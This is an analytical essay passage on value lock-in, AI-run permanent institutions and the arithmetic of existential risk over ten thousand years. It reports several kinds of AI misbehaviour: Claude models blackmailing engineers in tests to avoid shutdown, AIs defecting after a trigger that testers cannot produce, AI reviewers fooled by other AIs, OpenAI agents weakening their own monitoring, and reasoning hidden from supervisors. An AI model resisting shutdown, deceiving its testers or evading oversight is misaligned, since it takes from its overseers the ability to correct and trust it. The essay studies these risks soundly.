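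Finnveden and colleagues study lock-in, in which an important feature of the long-term future becomes fixed and other outcomes become very unlikely. Examples include human extinction and the permanent victory of one set of values. Ord's definition requires the feature to be "almost impossible to change". Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because AI systems built to dislike a change might be perfectly able to make it but never do so.

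They give four main reasons why past governments did not last, and explain how AI could remove each.

| Cause of instability | Example | How AI could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign intervention | The Spanish and their local allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century | A world government with AI forces would have no outside rivals |
| Ageing and succession | New leaders changed Soviet and Chinese communism | AI systems need not age, and spare copies protect them from accidents and assassins |
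| New technology | Printing helped Protestantism to spread | A group that already dominated could stay ahead of anyone a new invention favoured |
| Rebellion | Soldiers launch a coup or refuse to stop one | Loyal AI systems replace soldiers, police and officials |

Replacing soldiers and officials with AI would probably matter most, because a ruler whose army cannot defect is much harder to overthrow. Only two of the eleven Chinese dynasties above ended mainly through conquest, and Sandberg estimates that ending ageing would add only four years to the average dictator's rule. The list leaves out some suspected causes of state ageing, such as environmental damage and growing complexity, which loyal soldiers would not fix.

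### Storing a goal

Founders who leave only written rules can't answer questions about cases they did not foresee. Finnveden and colleagues therefore propose storing values in whole minds. An AI system could discuss hundreds of difficult cases with the founders, then give judgements on their behalf long after they died. If scientists learn to copy a human brain into software, the founders could leave copies of themselves. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, rather than the Supreme Court, what the US Constitution means.

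A stored mind would be a very large file, and radiation or worn hardware occasionally flips a bit from 0 to 1 or back. Computers can correct such errors by keeping several copies of each bit and regularly resetting them to the majority value. In the comments on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden calculates how well this would protect a petabyte of data (8 × 10^15 bits) for a billion years. He assumes that each copy of a bit has a 1.5 in 10^11 chance of flipping each day, a rate based on ordinary computer memory, and that the computer resets the copies daily.

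With three copies, a bit goes wrong only if two of them flip on the same day. Three pairs could do so, so the daily chance is 3 × (1.5 × 10^−11)^2, or about 7 in 10^22. Over 365 billion days, the chance is about 2.5 in 10^10 per bit. The same method gives the other rows of the table.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a bit goes wrong in a billion years | Result for the petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.6% | The data are lost |
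| 3 | 2.5 in 10^10 | About 2 million errors |
| 5 | 1.2 in 10^20 | A 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Earthquakes and careless staff can destroy a whole computer, so Finnveden also proposes storing the data at five separate sites. If each site has a 0.1% chance per day of losing its data, and someone restores it within a day, the data has a 99.96% chance of surviving the billion years. The two precautions together require 25 times the original storage, which would be feasible for a few crucial files.

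Finnveden and colleagues consider this step solid. It is solid for random hardware faults, but the calculation assumes that failures are independent. A war or a faulty update sent to all five sites could ruin every copy at once. Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If the whole storage system faced the same risk of destruction, it would have a 37% chance of lasting a million years, however many copies it held. Finnveden and colleagues expect AI systems to be hardier than people, because they could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid impact blocked the sun and killed crops.

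Someone also has to supply electricity and replace old hardware for all that time. The files can preserve the institution's goals only while the institution or a successor maintains the files.

### Applying old values to new cases

A perfectly preserved goal still needs interpretation. Suppose the founders ban engineered pathogens, and centuries later someone invents a tiny non-living machine that copies itself and spreads through the air. To decide whether the ban covers it, the stored mind would have to learn a lot of new science, and learning might change its values. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions rather than kept apart from everything else people know, and the same may be true of an AGI's values.

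Finnveden and colleagues suggest several precautions against this kind of value drift. For an important decision, the institution could restart many copies of the original mind and give each the evidence in a different order. If the answers depended on the order, the reasoning would be suspect. Copies that had learned little could also check those that had learned more, and report a problem if a fair summary of the new conclusion seemed to break a rule they would never want broken. The institution could frequently reset AI systems doing routine work to a tested state. AI researchers, which need longer memories, could work under supervisors that had spent less time on the subject.

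A check of this kind can reject good ideas as well as bad ones. In the late 1840s many doctors dismissed Ignaz Semmelweis's evidence that washing hands prevented deadly infections, and a stored panel of those doctors might have kept dismissing it. Finnveden and colleagues accept that whether a change counts as drift or as a sensible response to new facts depends on the goal.

When the copies cannot agree, the institution could choose an option that is imperfect but clearly not catastrophic, and keep its AI systems away from the argument that caused the disagreement. An extremely cautious institution could stop all philosophy, or even all technological progress. For existential risk, however, it may be unclear which option is safe. Allowing the self-copying machine could be a disaster, but banning everything whose safety is equally unclear would nearly halt technology.

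Majority voting is also less reliable for judgements than for bits. If five copies of a mind each misjudge 1% of cases independently, the majority will be wrong in only about 1 case in 100,000. But if 1 case in 1,000 triggers a flaw that all the copies share, the error rate can't fall below 1 in 1,000, even with a million copies.

A commenter on the forum version of *AGI and Lock-in* suggested that an AI system might find a convincing but mistaken argument that its goal requires something the founders never wanted, and that every copy would be persuaded for the same reason. Finnveden broadly agreed that this remains an open question for any civilisation that keeps thinking about its values. He suggested having many different people and AI systems review such arguments, and guessed that a competent, open-minded civilisation with plenty of time would probably get things right. Using AI systems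 of different designs should help, because they would have fewer flaws in common, but they might also interpret the goal differently. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that present-day AI reviewers are sometimes fooled by other AIs' write-ups, which is not reassuring.

### Keeping the AI systems loyal

The institution also needs AI systems that act on the official interpretation. This is part of the alignment problem, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version of this problem would be enough. The systems would need only human-level ability. A dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods because it would have no competitors. The systems' values also would not have to match the founders' exactly. For example, a ban on weapons of mass destruction could work well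 enough if its enforcers stopped every flagrant violation and rarely interfered with anything else.

Designers could test an AI system in thousands of simulated crises before trusting it. A disloyal system might still behave well in every test and betray the institution only after receiving a signal that the testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. To catch it, designers would need transparency tools that show how a system reaches its decisions from its internal computations. Finnveden and colleagues think such tools are more likely than not to work well eventually, if the institution chooses designs that are easy to inspect.

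The economist Robin Hanson doubts that digital minds would keep stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson, 2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations can also last indefinitely, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also be copied forever, but it "rots". *Will World Government Rot?* explains that programmers keep adding features and adapting a program to new hardware, until parts that used to be separate depend on one another. Each further change then becomes harder, and eventually someone discards the program and writes a new one. Hanson thinks legal systems decay in a similar way, and that global governance might too.

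Error correction can't prevent this kind of decay, because people make each change on purpose. An institution could leave its stored minds untouched, but it would still have to connect them to new computers and newer AI systems, and those connections could decay. Stopping all technological change would largely avoid the problem. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth partly because a civilisation could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. But complete stagnation might destroy most of humanity's potential, which would make it an existential catastrophe by the usual definition.

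They are less sure of alignment and long-term loyalty than of the other steps. They know of no credible objection to total stability, but cannot rule out every source of drift. They think it more likely than not that an institution could remove practically all the internal drift it wanted to. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they also think it more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they consider 20% the lowest probability the evidence supports.

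### Winning power and keeping it

Finnveden and colleagues are confident that an institution that already had unchallenged military and economic power could keep it. It could make as many loyal AI systems as it needed and use them to watch everyone else. Their main doubt is about cybersecurity, because a single attack might do more damage in a centralised world.

The cost of watching everyone depends on the price of computing. In 2022, it cost around $10 an hour to rent computing power roughly equal to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, one AI watcher for every person, day and night, would cost about $700 trillion a year, or around six times world output. If computing became a hundred times cheaper, this would fall to $7 trillion. Finnveden and colleagues cite past price falls of between 6 and 300 times per decade, so the cost is unlikely to be a lasting obstacle. They also think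 much less surveillance would probably be enough, as long as it stopped people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or leaving to settle space.

Getting that much power in the first place is harder. Hanson argues that this seems remotely possible only through "foom", in which one AI system rapidly becomes more capable than all of humanity, and he doubts that foom will happen. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, finds lock-in plausible but has called his own case for it thin. He expects advanced technology to protect better against ageing, disorder and natural disasters than against attacks by other powers, so military competition could keep the world changing.

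Finnveden accepts that competition between several powers could prevent lock-in. He still sees a real chance that one institution will dominate, that rivals will set up a joint institution as a compromise, or that each rival will become stable within its own territory. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that one power will dominate, because even a small lead could soon become decisive if AI speeds up its own development. He also considers a world in which defence is much easier than attack and several powers could coexist indefinitely, though past advantages for defenders, such as castles and trenches, were temporary.

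A stable balance of power would be enough to preserve several sets of values, but it might not keep existential risk low, because every power able to make a dangerous pathogen would have to keep enforcing a ban.

### From ten years to ten thousand

MacAskill argues that preventing extinction is not the only way people today can predictably affect the distant future. He calls an effect persistent and path-dependent if it lasts for a large part of civilisation's future and history could easily have gone another way. Such effects could come from rulers who live indefinitely, from people who design their children's or AI systems' values, or from whoever first claims distant star systems. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how valuable the future will be, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an AI takeover.

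This claim is too weak to show that a protective arrangement could last. For example, MacAskill thinks it could matter forever whether the United States or China came to dominate the world after the invention of superintelligent AI, even if the system of government later changed completely. He could be right even if no institution kept existential risk low for more than a century.

His most useful idea for the study of lifetimes is "lock-in escape velocity". A world government might at first secure its power for only 10 years. If it used that time to secure the next 20 years, and those 20 to secure the next 40, it would extend its secure period faster than time passed. Ten such periods, each twice as long as the last, would cover 10,230 years. If each had a 95% chance of success, the government would have a 60% chance of lasting through all ten and a 42% chance of lasting more than a million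 years. If every period were instead 10 years long, with the same 95% chance of success, its chance of lasting 10,000 years would be about 5 in 10^23.

The doubling makes the yearly risk of failure fall as the institution ages, as in the Lindy effect. A 90% chance of completing all ten periods would require about a 99% chance of success in each. MacAskill offers no evidence that rulers could achieve either figure, or that each extension would make a longer one possible. Past rulers had strong reasons to extend their power, yet their successors lost it. Those rulers did not have AI, so their failure is not conclusive, but it means the idea depends on AI, which nobody has tested for this purpose.

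MacAskill uses historical purges to show that people in power would try to entrench their beliefs. Between 1209 and 1229, a crusade called by Pope Innocent III killed about 200,000 Cathars, members of an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, and the sect had disappeared by 1350. The crusade is good evidence that rulers will go to extremes to suppress a rival belief, but it did not preserve Catholic unity, since Protestantism divided western Europe in the sixteenth century.

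### Alignment training in 2026

AI developers have begun to learn which kinds of alignment training carry over to new situations. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several kinds of training on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, mostly Claude Sonnet 4. It measured how often the model misbehaved in three fictional tests where it could pursue its assigned goal by doing something unethical, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

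| Training | Amount of text (tokens, or pieces of words) | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None of the new training | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI refusing similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar examples that also explain the ethical reasons | 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of examples with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million | About 1% |

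The result from training on advice is the most encouraging, because the training examples were very different from the tests. In the examples, a user faced the dilemma and the AI only gave advice, whereas in the tests the AI had to act. The model trained on advice also did best on a separate, broader assessment. The quality of the answers used in training mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the team left out the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

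In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of this kind of training lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less hopeful results from a similar method. The effects of documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later reasoning training, and documents about aligned AI made little difference in realistic tests. The two teams used different models and materials, so the results do not contradict each other, but they show that success with one version of the method may not carry over to another.

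Training can also hide a problem. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on situations like the blackmail test, its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in very different situations, it still misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. An institution that judged its AI systems by familiar tests could therefore wrongly believe they were loyal.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of AI models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, which makes the model harder to supervise by reading what it writes. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its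 agents had weakened the monitoring meant to oversee them.

These results don't refute Finnveden and colleagues, who described what a rich institution could do with plenty of time and no competitors, whereas the 2026 models came from companies racing one another. But a 1% failure rate after careful training, in tests lasting minutes, falls far short of loyalty over thousands of years. The transparency tools that are supposed to catch the remaining failures are also unfinished. Lindsey's team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of how models work, but has moved towards research that could help with safety within about 18 months.

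### Rulebooks and treaties

Developers still change their minds about what their models should value. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in 2023 and replaced it in January 2026. OpenAI published its equivalent, the Model Spec, in May 2024 and revised it several times by the end of 2025. Company plans also change quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has met or substantially changed, including one set in February 2026 and removed that October after the company met it. Frequent revision is sensible while developers are learning so much, but it also suggests that anyone who permanently fixed a model's values today would soon regret some of them.

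AI could also enforce agreements between countries. MacAskill proposes treaties under which two governments would build all their military and police AI systems to obey the agreed terms, and inspect each other's systems to verify this. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that rivals could design AI systems together to enforce a compromise. Either plan would have prevented the cheating that ended the INF Treaty, provided that inspectors could detect hidden loyalties in the AI systems, which nobody can yet do reliably.

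MacAskill thinks such a treaty could bind its members indefinitely, though it could also let them leave. The ABM and INF treaties let either side withdraw with six months' notice. If an AI-enforced treaty had the same exit clause, the AI would enforce that clause like any other, and the treaty would last only as long as both governments wanted it. Without an exit clause, fewer governments would sign. West Germany and Italy refused to accept a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty in the 1960s, even without AI enforcement.

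A 25-year trial period, like the one in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, might persuade more governments to join. The most dangerous moment would then be the end of the trial, when a government that had fallen behind or pulled ahead in AI could refuse to renew.

### Preserving a mistake

As with a world government, the features that made a good AI-run institution last would also make a bad one last. Some of the methods that Finnveden and colleagues describe could be cruel even if the institution's goals were good, because AI systems that are repeatedly reset and tested might be able to suffer. MacAskill expects the people most likely to become world dictators to be unusually sadistic or narcissistic, and such rulers would never have to listen to a critic. They might not need surveillance if they could design a population that approved of them. In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson describes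 a competent world government with bad values as the "most worrisome scenario", worse than one that decays.

Well-meaning founders could also do lasting harm. If European governments in 1700 had been able to make their laws unchangeable, they would probably have made the slave trade permanent. People today may be making similarly serious moral mistakes without noticing.

The danger is large even if a bad outcome is fairly unlikely. If a plan for a permanent institution has a 10% chance of producing a permanent tyranny, it carries as much existential risk as humanity would face in about 58 years at Ord's estimated rate of one in six per century. Delaying the plan by a few decades to develop better safeguards would probably be worthwhile if it greatly reduced that 10%, unless the other risks were much higher than Ord thinks.

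One response is to fix only a few prohibitions and leave everything else open to change. MacAskill, quoted in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), would rather remove the risk of value lock-in altogether, but prefers open-minded values to narrow ones if lock-in is unavoidable. He also admits to a "lock-in paradox", in which people may have to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more complete lock-in later. Finnveden and colleagues think it could be good to have an institution that could be changed only through a few approved processes, such as democratic voting or moral reflection.

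If mistaken, a short list of bans would do less damage than a complete moral code, and AI systems could interpret it more easily. A ban on engineered pathogens, for example, would not require taking a position on religion, taxes or who should govern. But enforcing even one ban would require access to every laboratory on Earth and enough force to overrule any government. Hanson's objection applies here, since a central power strong enough to keep humanity's future options open could also close them off. The founders could build the enforcers to refuse every order unrelated to the ban, but that safeguard would be only as reliable as the AI systems' alignment.

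The list would also need a procedure for correcting errors. As with constitutions, any procedure that lets people repair a ban also lets them disable it. Even a 0.1% chance of repeal each year would make the pathogen ban very unlikely to last 10,000 years, however loyal its enforcers were. A ban that was much harder to repeal would also be very hard to correct.

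## From institutional lifetimes to existential risk over ten thousand years

Humanity could survive the failure of a protective arrangement if people set up another before a catastrophe happened. The chance of surviving 10,000 years therefore depends on how much of that time is unprotected and how dangerous those periods are. Arrangements that lasted only 200 years each could be enough, but the gaps between them would have to average about one year unless the danger itself declined.

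### One in six, century after century

Ord estimates a one in six chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. Politicians still cite this figure, but in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), a minister gave it as the chance of extinction, which is a narrower category than existential catastrophe.

If every century carried the same risk, the total would reach 84% over 1,000 years, and humanity would have only about a 1 in 83 million chance of surviving 10,000. Ord does not claim that the risk will stay constant, and part of it may not. According to the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Ord attributes about 10 percentage points to AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and about 3 each to engineered pandemics and unforeseen human-made dangers. The AI risk may be a one-off, if people either lose control of the first very powerful systems or learn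 to build safe ones. But even if it vanished after this century and the other risks stayed at about 7% a century, the chance of surviving 10,000 years would be only about 1 in 1,600.

For a 90% chance of surviving ten thousand years, existential risk would have to average about 0.1% a century, roughly 160 times lower than Ord's estimate.

### What a later fall in risk is worth

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model devised by Ord. Each century that humanity survives has the same value v, each carries the same risk r of extinction, and nothing after extinction has any value. The expected value of the future is then

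V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

If people reduce this century's risk by a fraction f but leave later risks unchanged, their chance of surviving the century rises by fr. Surviving is worth v/r, counting both this century and the expected later ones, so the gain is fr × v/r = fv. The risk r cancels out because, when risk is higher, the same fractional cut prevents more of it but the expected future is shorter. Halving this century's risk is therefore worth half a century's value, whether the risk starts at 20% or 2%.

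In the same model, an arrangement that removed all risk for N centuries and then failed would add only N centuries of value. If it lasted 220 years, the mean lifetime of Arbesman's empires, it would add 2.2 centuries.

Reducing risk now is worth much more if later centuries will be safe for some other reason. In Thorstad's version of the time of perils, the risk stays at r for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level, s. Reducing this century's risk by f is then worth

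fv[1 − (1 − r)^N] + fr(1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is always less than one century. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by the value of that period. The table gives Thorstad's results, in centuries of value, for a 10% cut in this century's risk when r is 20%.

| Risk per century after the perilous period | Peril lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
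|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

If the perilous period is short, cutting the later risk to a tenth makes today's effort about ten times as valuable. If the period lasts 50 centuries, humanity has about a 1 in 70,000 chance of surviving it, so lower risk afterwards adds little to the value of today's effort.

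*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for Rethink Priorities, measures time in years and allows for the danger returning after a safe period. It also varies how long an action keeps reducing risk. The next table shows the value of cutting risk by one part in 10,000, in days of life at today's value, if every future year is worth the same.

| How risk behaves | Cut lasts 5 years | 50 years | 500 years | 2,000 years |
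|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays constant | 0.2 | 1.7 | 11 | 16 |
| One perilous period | 3.2 | 32 | 76 | 114 |
| Two perilous periods | 2.7 | 26 | 62 | 140 |

With one perilous period, a cut in existential risk that lasts 50 years is worth ten times as much as one that lasts 5. Extending it from 50 years to 500 only slightly more than doubles its value, because most of the danger is over by then. A second perilous period makes short-lived cuts less valuable, since humanity may not survive it, but makes a 2,000-year cut more valuable, presumably because that cut covers both periods.

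Muñoz Morán doubts that large reductions in risk often last more than 50 years, because political or technological changes weaken them and someone else would probably have made similar reductions eventually. The guess is plausible, since half of international organisations end within about 65 years.

The results depend heavily on how safe the safe periods are. A comment on the report, *Why are these expected values finite even in the limit?*, points out that the yearly risk never falls below 1 in 10,000, so the chance of surviving a million years is about 1 in 10^43. That floor is about 1% a century, which is the top row of Thorstad's table. With a floor of 0.01% a century, cutting risk before a short perilous period would be about 100 times as valuable. Rethink Priorities' *How bad would human extinction be?* likewise concludes that reducing risk has enormous value only in certain scenarios.

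### A series of short-lived arrangements

The same idea of alternating safe and dangerous periods can describe a series of protective arrangements. Suppose that each arrangement lasts L years on average and each gap lasts G years. The yearly risk of catastrophe is p while an arrangement works and u during a gap. In the long run, the average yearly risk is

(Lp + Gu)/(L + G).

As an illustration, suppose L is 200 years, close to the mean for Arbesman's empires, and G is 20 years. Let u be 0.00182, which is Ord's one in six spread evenly over a century, and let p be 0.000001, which is Ord's estimate for natural disasters alone. This value of p assumes the arrangement prevents almost every human-made catastrophe. The average yearly risk is then (0.0002 + 0.0364)/220, or about 0.000166. Humanity's chance of survival is about 85% over 1,000 years and 19% over 10,000. If the lengths of the arrangements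 and gaps vary randomly around their averages, the 10,000-year figure rises only to about 20%.

| Average life of an arrangement | Average gap | Chance of surviving 1,000 years | Chance of surviving 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No arrangement | Permanent | 16% | 1 in 83 million |
| 200 years | 50 years | 69% | 2.6% |
| 200 years | 20 years | 85% | 19% |
| 20 years | 2 years | 85% | 19% |
| 200 years | 5 years | 96% | 64% |
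| 1,000 years | 20 years | 96% | 69% |
| 200 years | 1 year | 99% | 90% |

In the 200-year example with 20-year gaps, the gaps account for more than 99% of the risk, so making the arrangements safer would barely help. The share of time spent in gaps matters far more than how long each arrangement lasts. Arrangements as short-lived as a typical constitution do just as well as 200-year ones if their gaps are also a tenth as long.

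Allowing successors makes the task look much easier. A single arrangement would need a mean lifetime of about 95,000 years to have a 90% chance of lasting 10,000. With successors, a mean lifetime of 200 years is enough, but there would be about 50 handovers, and the gaps between arrangements would have to average about one year.

Past gaps have often been longer. Governments took about six years to replace the International Institute of Agriculture, and even the 14 months between START I and New START exceed the target. One very long gap can also add more risk than many quick handovers. If China's nearly 370 years of division after the Han dynasty were a gap in protection, the chance of catastrophe during that gap alone would be 49%.

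### War, new dangers and better defences

The calculation assumes that a gap is no more dangerous than the present century. But the war or revolution that destroys an arrangement may make people more likely to use the weapons that the arrangement controlled. If the risk during gaps were ten times higher, the 19% chance of surviving 10,000 years would fall to about 1 in 15 million. A 90% chance of survival would then require gaps averaging about 38 days.

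The collapse itself could also be dangerous, however quickly a successor appeared. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models AI development, separates the risk that builds up while a dangerous system exists from the risk of each step to a stronger one. The calculation for successive arrangements includes only risk that builds up over time. If each collapse added a one-off 1% chance of catastrophe, the 19% would fall to 12%. For arrangements lasting 20 years with two-year gaps, it would fall to 0.2%, because they would collapse about 450 times. Long-lived institutions therefore have an advantage if collapses are dangerous, because they collapse less often.

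However, a collapse that destroyed technology might make a gap safer for a while if it left people unable to engineer a pathogen. Blanco, Haqq-Misra and Profitiliotis (2026), in *Projections of Earth's Technosphere*, simulated ten possible futures over 1,000 years. Civilisation was technologically active for between 38% and 100% of the time, depending on the scenario. In the scenarios where collapse was possible, they assumed that recovery would take between 20 and 100 years. The danger would return once people regained the technology, as in the seesaw future that worried WIPP's forecasters.

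Dangerous knowledge may also accumulate. In one version of the model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), steady economic growth raises the yearly risk of extinction by a constant amount. If the risk during gaps rose each century by a tenth of its present level, it would reach 11 times that level after 10,000 years. With 200-year arrangements and 20-year gaps, the chance of surviving that long would be about 1 in 21,000.

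Better defences would instead improve humanity's chances of survival. If the risk during gaps halved every 500 years, the same arrangements would give humanity nearly a 90% chance of surviving 10,000 years. If it halved every century, humanity would have a 77% chance of escaping human-made catastrophe forever, even with no protective arrangement. Defences that need no upkeep, like the rock around buried nuclear waste, would be especially useful because they would keep working during a gap.

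Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give an economic reason to expect existential risk to fall. As people become richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. In the model, yearly risk is proportional to A^α × x^β. A is the level of technology, which sets the most that people could consume, and x is the share of that maximum they allow themselves. Because β is larger than α, consuming a smaller share can more than offset the danger from new technology.

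For example, let α be 1 and β be 2. If technology doubles and people halve x, they consume as much as before, but the risk halves, because 2 × (1/2)² = 1/2. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that the best policy can make risk rise at first and then fall. Humanity has some chance of surviving forever only if the risk falls fast enough for its total over all future time to be finite.

Freezing technology would not achieve this if dangerous technologies already exist, because they would still pose a risk every year. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that risk is usually lowest at a rate of technological growth above zero.

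Thorstad doubts that governments would follow the best policy, since each has reason to leave the cost of safety to others. The model also assumes a planner who keeps setting safety policy as technology advances, and it does not cover what happens if the planner loses power. It is therefore better evidence that a lasting government could reduce risk than that humanity could do without one.

### When the hazard itself is uncertain

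All these calculations treat the hazard as known, but nobody knows how long a future arrangement would last. Suppose there is a 90% chance that protection soon fails for good, leaving an existential risk of one in six per century, and a 10% chance that a nearly permanent arrangement keeps the risk at one in a million per year. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is close to zero in the first case and about 99% in the second, so the overall chance is about 10% × 99%, or 9.9%.

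The historical average lifetime hardly affects this result. If ordinary institutions lasted 400 years instead of 220, their chance of lasting 10,000 years would still be negligible, and the answer would remain close to 10%. Averaging the two yearly risks before calculating survival would wrongly give a chance of only about 1 in 13 million.

Survival would also be evidence about which possibility was true. If humanity were still here after 1,000 years, the probability of the nearly permanent arrangement would have risen from 10% to 41%, and after 2,000 years to 81%. The expected risk would fall over time even though the risk does not fall under either possibility, just as a mixed population of institutions seems to become safer when the fragile ones end first.

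A small credence in near-permanence can therefore matter more than all the lifetimes in the historical record. Thorstad accepts that even a small chance of a permanent fall in risk could make reducing risk today extremely valuable, but replies that both the size of that chance and the kind of fall need support. *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) calls the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". *High risk, low reward* more cautiously calls it poorly supported, and leaves aside arguments that AI will end the danger.

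Whether the fall in risk is permanent makes a large difference. Suppose that risk drops to 0.01% a century but returns to one in six for one century in every ten. Humanity would have a 16% chance of surviving 10,000 years, so a 10% credence in this future would add 1.6 percentage points to the overall chance of survival. The same credence in a permanent fall would add 9.9 percentage points.

The most developed argument that institutions could become nearly permanent is that AI could run them without ageing or rebelling. David Bernard's 2023 report for Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that may be needed to show that AI will end the time of perils and make reducing existential risk overwhelmingly valuable. If all 18 were necessary and independent, giving each a 75% chance would make the whole case 0.56% likely, and a 50% chance would make it 0.00038% likely. Bernard offers these figures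 only as an illustration, since some premises may be unnecessary and many are probably correlated.

These figures are also too low for the question of survival, because several premises concern whether the future would be good or how to value it. Five premises bear directly on whether AI could keep risk low: AI that shares human goals can deal with the other existential risks, it can stop AI that doesn't share those goals, it stays aligned indefinitely, bad actors don't gain control of it, and no unknown danger defeats it. Again assuming independence, the chance that all five hold is about 24% if each is 75% likely, and about 3% if each is 50% likely.

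A 10% credence lies between these results, so it is not absurd, but it depends on judgements that can be tested only slightly against the historical record. Whether the requirement to stay aligned indefinitely can be met is especially uncertain, because alignment training has had mixed results so far.
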